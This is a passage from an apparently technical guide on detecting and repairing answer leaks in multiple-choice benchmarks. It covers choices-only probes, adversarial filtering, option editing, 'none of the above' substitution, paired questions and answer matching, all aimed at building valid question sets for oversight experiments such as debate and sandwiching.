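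Real probes are not independent, however. On Ovcharov's exam, 10 of 12 models chose the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of the items, compared with the 25% expected if they guessed independently. If two probes agree on 47% of the clean items, and equally often whether or not the first one is right, both will be right on about 38 of the 320 clean items instead of 20. Probes that tend to choose the same options will also miss the same leaks, so it helps to use probes from different developers and to include a trained one. Brown and colleagues found that their two trained probes, a language model and a much simpler classifier, flagged largely different questions for removal.

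Shuffling the options doesn't fix this. Ovcharov rejected an item if Haiku chose the key in at least five of eight orders, which random guessing would do on only 2.7% of items. But a model that favors one option for its wording will choose it in all eight orders. If that preference has nothing to do with the key, the favored option will still be the key on a quarter of items. Haiku so often had a firm preference for a distractor that it probably also got some items right all eight times through a lucky preference.

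In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) used a very strict rule that dropped an item if all seven of their models picked the key from the options alone, each with more than 80% confidence. This removed 4.4% of MMLU, 3.5% of ARC and nothing from CommonsenseQA. They took such agreement as a sign that the models had trained on the item, but a strong cue or an easily inferred question would produce it too. Balepur and colleagues similarly object that the study doesn't account for how the models succeeded. They flagged only successes where the inferred question didn't match the real one, and found that ten models given the full items averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items.

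### Adversarial filtering

Larger projects filter in repeated rounds. The best-known method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense problems and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested more widely. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, and discard the part it trained on.
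2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the answers in the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they exceed a threshold. Then return to step 2.

The process stops when too few items exceed the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size. Le Bras and colleagues applied it to SNLI, the inference dataset with the hypothesis-only leaks. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong model at the time, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. When the model was given only the hypothesis, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the one-in-three rate of blind guessing.

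Repeating the filtering made a difference, as RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the researchers removed the same number of items in a single pass with a single model. Removing items changes which of the others are predictable, so a cue that was weak in the full set can become useful in the remaining items.

Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons. This is a particular risk because their classifiers used the whole item, including the premise. For an oversight experiment, the classifiers should use only the options. Otherwise the filter removes questions that a model can answer properly, which may be the ones where it could help a non-expert.

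### Why the remaining items need a fresh probe

In the 400-item example, the single probe would score 0% on the 240 items that remain, because the experimenter removed everything it got right. That score contains no information about leaks. Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, on the items that Ovcharov's filter kept, although GPT-5.6 could still guess about half of them correctly.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) has a milder example from the QuALITY reading test. The researchers deleted the passages and dropped every question that at least two of three models still answered correctly. Qwen3-8B, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 33% on the remaining questions without the passages, compared with 25% by chance. All three filtering models came from Google, so they may well have missed the same clues.

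Filtering also affects models unequally. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied AFLite with different models as the filter and found that the resulting set can be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. With the strongest filters, all the tested models scored between 35% and 45% on SNLI and a related set, so small differences could change their ranking. In an oversight experiment, the judge model should therefore not do the filtering. It would remove items it guesses correctly and keep those it guesses wrongly, which could lower its unaided score and make any later help look more effective.

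A better approach is to keep one strong model out of the filtering and test it on the remaining items, then train a new probe on those items with cross-validation. If the set fails again and the experimenter removes the items that the reserved model guessed correctly, the next check needs a different model, because the reserved one is now part of the filter. Removing items also makes the score less precise. For a score at chance on four-option items, the upper limit is 3.6 points above chance with 400 items and 4.6 points above with 240.

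### Changes in difficulty and subject

Filtered sets tend to be harder, even when the model sees the stem. Ovcharov gave models the full versions of 400 kept and 200 rejected items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.0% on the kept items and 90.5% on the rejected ones, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.0% and 79.0%. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. Published scores for experts and non-experts therefore don't apply to a filtered set, and the experimenter has to measure both groups again on the remaining items.

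Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. Ovcharov's filter kept 74.3% of the items on administrative law but only 61.4% of those on general legal knowledge. Gupta and colleagues, who also removed easy and near-duplicate items, dropped 73% of MMLU's high-school government and politics questions but only 4% of its abstract algebra questions. If a technique works better in some subjects than in others, this shift changes its measured benefit for reasons unrelated to leaks. If enough items remain, the experimenter can sample them to restore the original subject shares, or weight the results by subject.

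Brown and colleagues compare each filtered set with sets of the same size from which they removed items at random. On VSI-Bench, hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions and widened the gap between a fine-tuned model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing 100 flagged questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 1,000 random removals. This control takes little effort and is worth running because it accounts for sampling variation. However, *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that it can't show that removing flaws caused the change, because the filtered items may also differ in content and difficulty.

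Filtering can also concentrate wrong keys. A guesser who infers the question and answers it correctly will not pick a wrong key, so items with wrong keys tend to survive. If 8 of the 400 items have wrong keys and all 8 are among the 240 that remain, the error rate rises from 2% to 3.3%. Gupta and colleagues warn of this effect in their filtered sets, and their attempt to remove the wrong keys automatically didn't work well.

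## Repairing or replacing questions that fail

Filtering works when there are questions to spare, but a set of 198 questions such as GPQA Diamond has few. An experimenter can instead keep the questions whose options leak the answer and repair them. Editing the options takes the least work. Writing extra questions for the same options takes more work, but it guarantees a choices-only score at chance. Removing the options eliminates the leak, but debaters then no longer have two given answers to argue over.

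### Editing the options

Educational researchers have had rules for writing multiple-choice questions for decades. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, compiled 31 of them and checked them against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. An online summary, *Haladyna (2002)*, lists them in full. Several are meant to remove cues that help guessers. The options should be about the same length and have the same grammatical structure and kind of content. Distractors should all be plausible and based on mistakes that students typically make. These rules are for classroom tests, so a question set that follows them may still contain cues that only a model would detect.

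The easiest edit is to delete an option. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, recommends three options per item, because the fourth and fifth are often so implausible that no student would choose them. If a four-option item's only cue is one absurd distractor, a guesser who rules it out is right 33% of the time. Deleting that distractor leaves the guesser's accuracy unchanged but raises the chance level from 25% to 33%, so the guesser no longer beats chance. In an MMLU-Pro item inherited from MMLU, deleting the six distractors written by GPT-4-Turbo restores the original four options. This would probably lower those items' leak share from around 34% towards the 19% measured on MMLU with the same trained probe.

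**Length.** Haladyna blames long keys on tired writers, who write out a full correct answer and then put little effort into the distractors. Shortening the key is usually safer than lengthening the distractors, because extra detail can accidentally make a distractor true. In the MMLU-Pro item about bacteria, an editor could cut the key from six cell components to three, the number in each distractor. An expert would then have to check that every distractor names at least one component that bacteria do have, because a distractor without one would also be a right answer.

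**Category.** The item about exothermic reactions breaks the rule on similar content because the car engine is the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* presents replacing the car engine with a gas stove as a repair. The change stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from answering correctly from the choices alone, but it made a distractor, the glass bottle, the odd one out. That is harmless in one item, but if an editor did the same throughout a set, a guesser could notice that the odd one out is never the key and rule it out every time. It would be better to replace the glass bottle too, or to make the odd one out the key in about a quarter of the four-option items that have one.

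When different people wrote the key and the distractors, one editor can reword all the options. Ideally the editor doesn't know which option is the key, and so can't take more care over it. An expert then checks that each option still means the same thing. Rewording should remove most differences in style, but it won't fix implausible distractors.

Careful editing seems to work fairly well. For *MedQA-MM*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 propose the smallest edit that would remove a particular cue, and kept the edit only if the item still had the same single best answer. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled option edits medically valid and 148 at least partial improvements. These edits had already passed a screening, so the rate for unscreened ones would be lower. Among 46 items where only a distractor's wording about location or direction had changed, seven edits had the side effect of making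 a distractor the longest option.

### Revisions that added new faults

Benchmark makers have also revised whole sets, with mixed results. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues compared three revised sets with their originals. The table also includes the trained choices-only scores from Chandak and colleagues.

| Revision | What the revision achieved | What got worse or didn't change |
|---|---|---|
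| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Items with several correct answers: 18% to 4%. Items with options of unequal length: 52% to 43% | Items with inconsistent grammar: 68% to 79%. Trained choices-only accuracy: 87% to 93% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Average accuracy of ten models: 79% to 63% | Items with implausible distractors: 7% to 17%. Items with distractors that are in fact correct: 10% to 22% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Redux | Average accuracy of ten models: 79% to 81%, after corrections to the keys | Items flagged for shortcuts: 12% and 13% |

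*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), which introduced GoldenSwag, argues that a test loses its validity if solvers can infer the answer from the options without the context. The revision seemed to reduce this problem when models were prompted, but the scores of trained models showed that it had made the problem worse. This should worry anyone who plans a repair, because an experimenter who had only prompted models would have approved the set.

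MMLU-Pro shows that a drop in scores is weak evidence that a repair worked, because part of the drop comes from items with two right answers, where some models pick the one marked wrong. The MMLU-Redux result is expected, since correcting an answer key doesn't change the wording of the options.

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether models could repair items by themselves. They gave three models TruthfulQA items, along with the writing errors that *BenchMarker* had found in each item, and asked for corrected versions.

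| Model | Items with two or more errors, before and after | Items with no errors afterwards | Items with a new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% to 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% to 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% to 68% | 26% | 62% |

The items improved overall, but more than half gained a new error. Wang and colleagues' better results are probably due in large part to their narrower method, which removed one cue at a time and discarded edits that failed. The two studies measured different things, though, so the comparison is rough. A model can still save an editor time by drafting changes if somebody checks each one.

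### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

A program can alter a whole question set without writing any new distractors. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, removed one option at random from each item and added "none of the above", which became the right answer whenever the key was removed. On average, 18 open-weight models scored about 12 points lower on the altered tests than on the originals. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, similarly replaced the key with "none of the above" in a quarter of four-option items and replaced a distractor in the rest, so a model that always picks "none of the above" scores at chance.

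This balance matters because the phrase can give clever students a clue, according to Haladyna, who advises against using it. *BizCompass* (2026), a benchmark of business knowledge, bans it from its options to prevent such cues. If every item contains the phrase and it is correct exactly as often as any other option, its presence gives no clue to the answer.

A "none of the above" option mainly prevents success by elimination. A solver who has ruled out every other option can no longer be sure that the last one is right. Most of the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested lost 10 to 20 points. When DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "none of the above", it was right 85% of the time, but it chose that option on only 58% of the items where it was correct. On the rest, it mostly picked a wrong option. This is consistent with a habit of picking whichever option looks best, although the model may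 also have been reluctant to choose "none of the above" at all, as some students are.

Cues in the wording of the key mostly survive, because the key is still there in three-quarters of the items. Suppose the wording gives away the key in 20% of the items in a four-option set, so that a guesser who sees only the options scores 40%. After the change, the guesser still finds the key in three-quarters of those items. If they guess blindly when the key is missing, they score about 36%. If they notice that no option looks like a key and choose "none of the above", they score 40% again.

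The method also fails on items that ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. If the program removes the best answer, the second-best becomes the right choice, so "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues used a trained classifier to identify these items, which they estimated make up about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged. In a test sample, the classifier caught nearly 99% of them.

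The change doesn't suit a two-option debate very well. Only one real answer would remain, so the judge would be deciding whether that answer is right, and the opposing debater would have no answer of their own to defend.

### Writing several questions for the same options

A stronger remedy is to write more questions, so that each option is the key once. Suppose four items share the options "sodium flowing in", "potassium flowing out", "calcium flowing in" and "chloride flowing in":

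| Question | Key |
|---|---|
| What causes the rising phase of a nerve impulse? | Sodium flowing in |
| What causes the falling phase? | Potassium flowing out |
| What triggers the release of neurotransmitter at the end of a nerve cell? | Calcium flowing in |
| What makes a nerve cell less likely to fire when GABA-A receptors open? | Chloride flowing in |

Someone who sees only the options may notice that potassium is the only one flowing out and choose it every time. They will be right once in four. The same is true of any other strategy. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the guesser picks option j. The list looks the same each time, so these probabilities don't change from item to item, and the expected accuracy over n items with n options is

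$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The guesser has to pick an option, so the probabilities add up to 1. Even guessing one of the missing questions perfectly doesn't help, because the guesser would then pick the same option on all four items.

Two questions are enough only if there are two options. If only the sodium and potassium questions existed, a guesser who could tell that the other two options were never keys would be right half the time. A pair of questions with the same two options and opposite keys therefore suits a debate. The honest side then defends each answer in one debate, and the dishonest side defends it in the other.

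The guarantee requires both questions in a pair to list the options in the same order, because otherwise habits such as always picking A could push the score above or below chance. It also requires each item to be answered separately. A person who sees both questions and knows the answer to one can work out the answer to the other, so each participant should see only one of them. When training a probe, the experimenter should keep both questions in the same data split, because a probe that has learned the key of one may pick the same option for the other, which would push its score below chance.

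COPA, a two-option test of everyday cause and effect, is an example of a repaired question set. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that a model trained on the options alone scored 59.6%, against 50% by chance. Five fluent English speakers then wrote 500 new questions for the existing options. One original item asks why a woman hummed to herself, and the options are that she was in a good mood, which is correct, or that she was nervous. The new item asks why the woman trembled, which makes "she was nervous" the correct answer.

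The new questions changed what models learned. When trained on the original questions alone, BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 83.9% on the test items that could be solved from the options and 71.9% on the rest. After training on both versions, it scored 74.7% and 74.4%. Some of the change came from having twice as much training data, since training on both versions with only the original amount of data left a gap of four points.

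The new questions were slightly worse than the old ones. By a majority vote of three, crowd workers got 97% of a sample of the balanced set right, compared with 100% for the original, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) fell from 0.97 to 0.80. It helps to change the question as little as possible. In an example from *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), a woman tolerates a friend's difficult behaviour in one version and no longer tolerates it in the other. In both versions, the options are that the friend was going through a hard time or was taking advantage of her.

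For expert questions, how hard it is to write a second question that makes a distractor correct depends on the type of item. Calculations are easy because the writer can change the numbers. For example, the list 25, 26, …, 100 contains 76 whole numbers, and starting it at 26 makes the distractor 75 correct. In other types of item, a distractor may not be a sensible answer to any question. Searching an existing set for ready-made pairs avoids writing new questions, but Balepur and Rudinger could pair up only 11% of the items they searched, mostly ones about common sense and school science. A specialised set would probably yield fewer.

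Medical exams may be a better source. Haladyna describes a format called extended matching, in which several questions about different patients share one long list of signs and symptoms. Choices-only accuracy can still exceed chance if some options are correct more often than others, but an experimenter could select or add questions until each option is correct equally often.

Shared options don't remove cues that depend on the stem, such as a word that appears in both it and the key, so these cues need a separate check.

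### Removing the options

Some questions don't need options. *BizCompass* converts an item to multiple choice only if it scores highly enough on conceptual clarity and on its potential to reveal misconceptions, and otherwise leaves it open-ended. If the options in an existing multiple-choice item give away the answer, an experimenter can turn the item into an open question.

The difficulty is marking the answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a language model compares each response with a reference answer, usually the original key. The model only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself.

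They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher, comparing answers with a reference. DeepSeek V3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 when it compared answers with a reference but only 0.72 when it graded them without one. Agreement was just 0.26 for multiple-choice scores on the same problems, mainly because the model being tested often chose the right option for problems it couldn't solve without options.

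MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have no program that checks answers automatically, so people graded the responses against the reference answers. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. This is good evidence that answer matching can replace human markers for short factual answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone tries to fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or listing several. In an experiment with people, a simple precaution is to ask for one answer and set a word limit.

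Many items can't be converted to free-response questions. A stem such as "Which of the following is true?" has no answer without its options, and other questions have several good answers. In GPQA Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions could be kept. Across GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of the questions, and those that remained were weighted more towards science and mathematics. Raman and colleagues used a cruder filter on MMLU-Pro, which removed stems that mentioned the options or were incomplete sentences. It kept 7,130 of 12,032 items, but some of those still had no answer that a program could mark. Some of the questions that fail can be made usable by rewriting them to be more specific or listing several acceptable answers.

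An experimenter who wants to keep automatic marking can hide the options at first. Raman and colleagues tested a format in which the model answers the open question before seeing the options, then chooses the option that matches its answer. Participants in a sandwiching experiment could do the same, writing down their answer before the options appear. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still guess from the options at the second step, so the written answers are worth comparing with the choices.

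### Finding a rival answer for a debate

Open questions work well for sandwiching, where a participant can write an answer after talking to the model. A debate also needs a second answer for the other side to defend. An invented one has the same problems as an ordinary distractor, but people and models often produce plausible wrong answers that could be used instead.

Raman and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of mathematics and programming tests whose distractors came from the wrong answers of 60 open models. They followed the same procedure to make options for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. An experimenter could adapt it for expert questions as follows:

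1. Give the open question to several people or models.
2. Use answer matching to separate the right responses from the wrong ones, and have an expert check the wrong ones.
3. Pick one of the wrong responses at random as the rival answer.
4. Take the correct answer from the same group of responses, and trim both to a similar length.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. If the wrong answer came from a model and the right one from a textbook, the pair would have the same fault as HellaSwag, where the style of an ending reveals who wrote it. The third step picks at random because always using the most tempting mistake could push unaided judges' accuracy below 50%. The method doesn't work for questions that everybody gets right. For questions that nobody gets right, the experimenter needs to have the reference answer reworded in the style of the wrong answer. Even a well-matched pair may still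 differ, since people who know the answer may state it more confidently.

### Testing again after every repair

A repaired set needs the same tests as a new one, including a check of the answer keys and a probe trained on the repaired items. Reusing a probe trained on the old versions isn't enough, because it may rely on cues the repairs removed and miss cues they added. Experts should also answer a sample of the complete items. If their accuracy falls after an edit to the options, the edit may have created a second right answer or made the keyed answer less accurate.

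Items with shared options need a different test because their choices-only accuracy is at chance by design. The experimenter can give a probe the options and one word of the stem, as Feng and colleagues did with inference data. For a debate, the test has to use the answer pairs the judge will see, even if the original questions had no options.

A score below chance doesn't prove success either. After filtering and repair, MedQA-MM has 1,000 items, 22.6% of the candidates. Models scored 12.3% on it from the options alone, although blind guessing would score 20% on one of its three sources. This is probably because the selection favoured items that models got wrong, as with Ovcharov's filtered exam. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

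Even a sound choices-only result goes out of date as models improve. *HellaSwag* (2019) filtered its wrong endings against the strongest models of the time, and concluded that benchmarks would have to keep evolving along with the models. Seven years later, a majority vote of three models picked the right ending for 84% of a sample without seeing the beginning. An experimenter should therefore record which models a set was tested against and when, and repeat the test before using the set with a stronger judge, debater or assistant.
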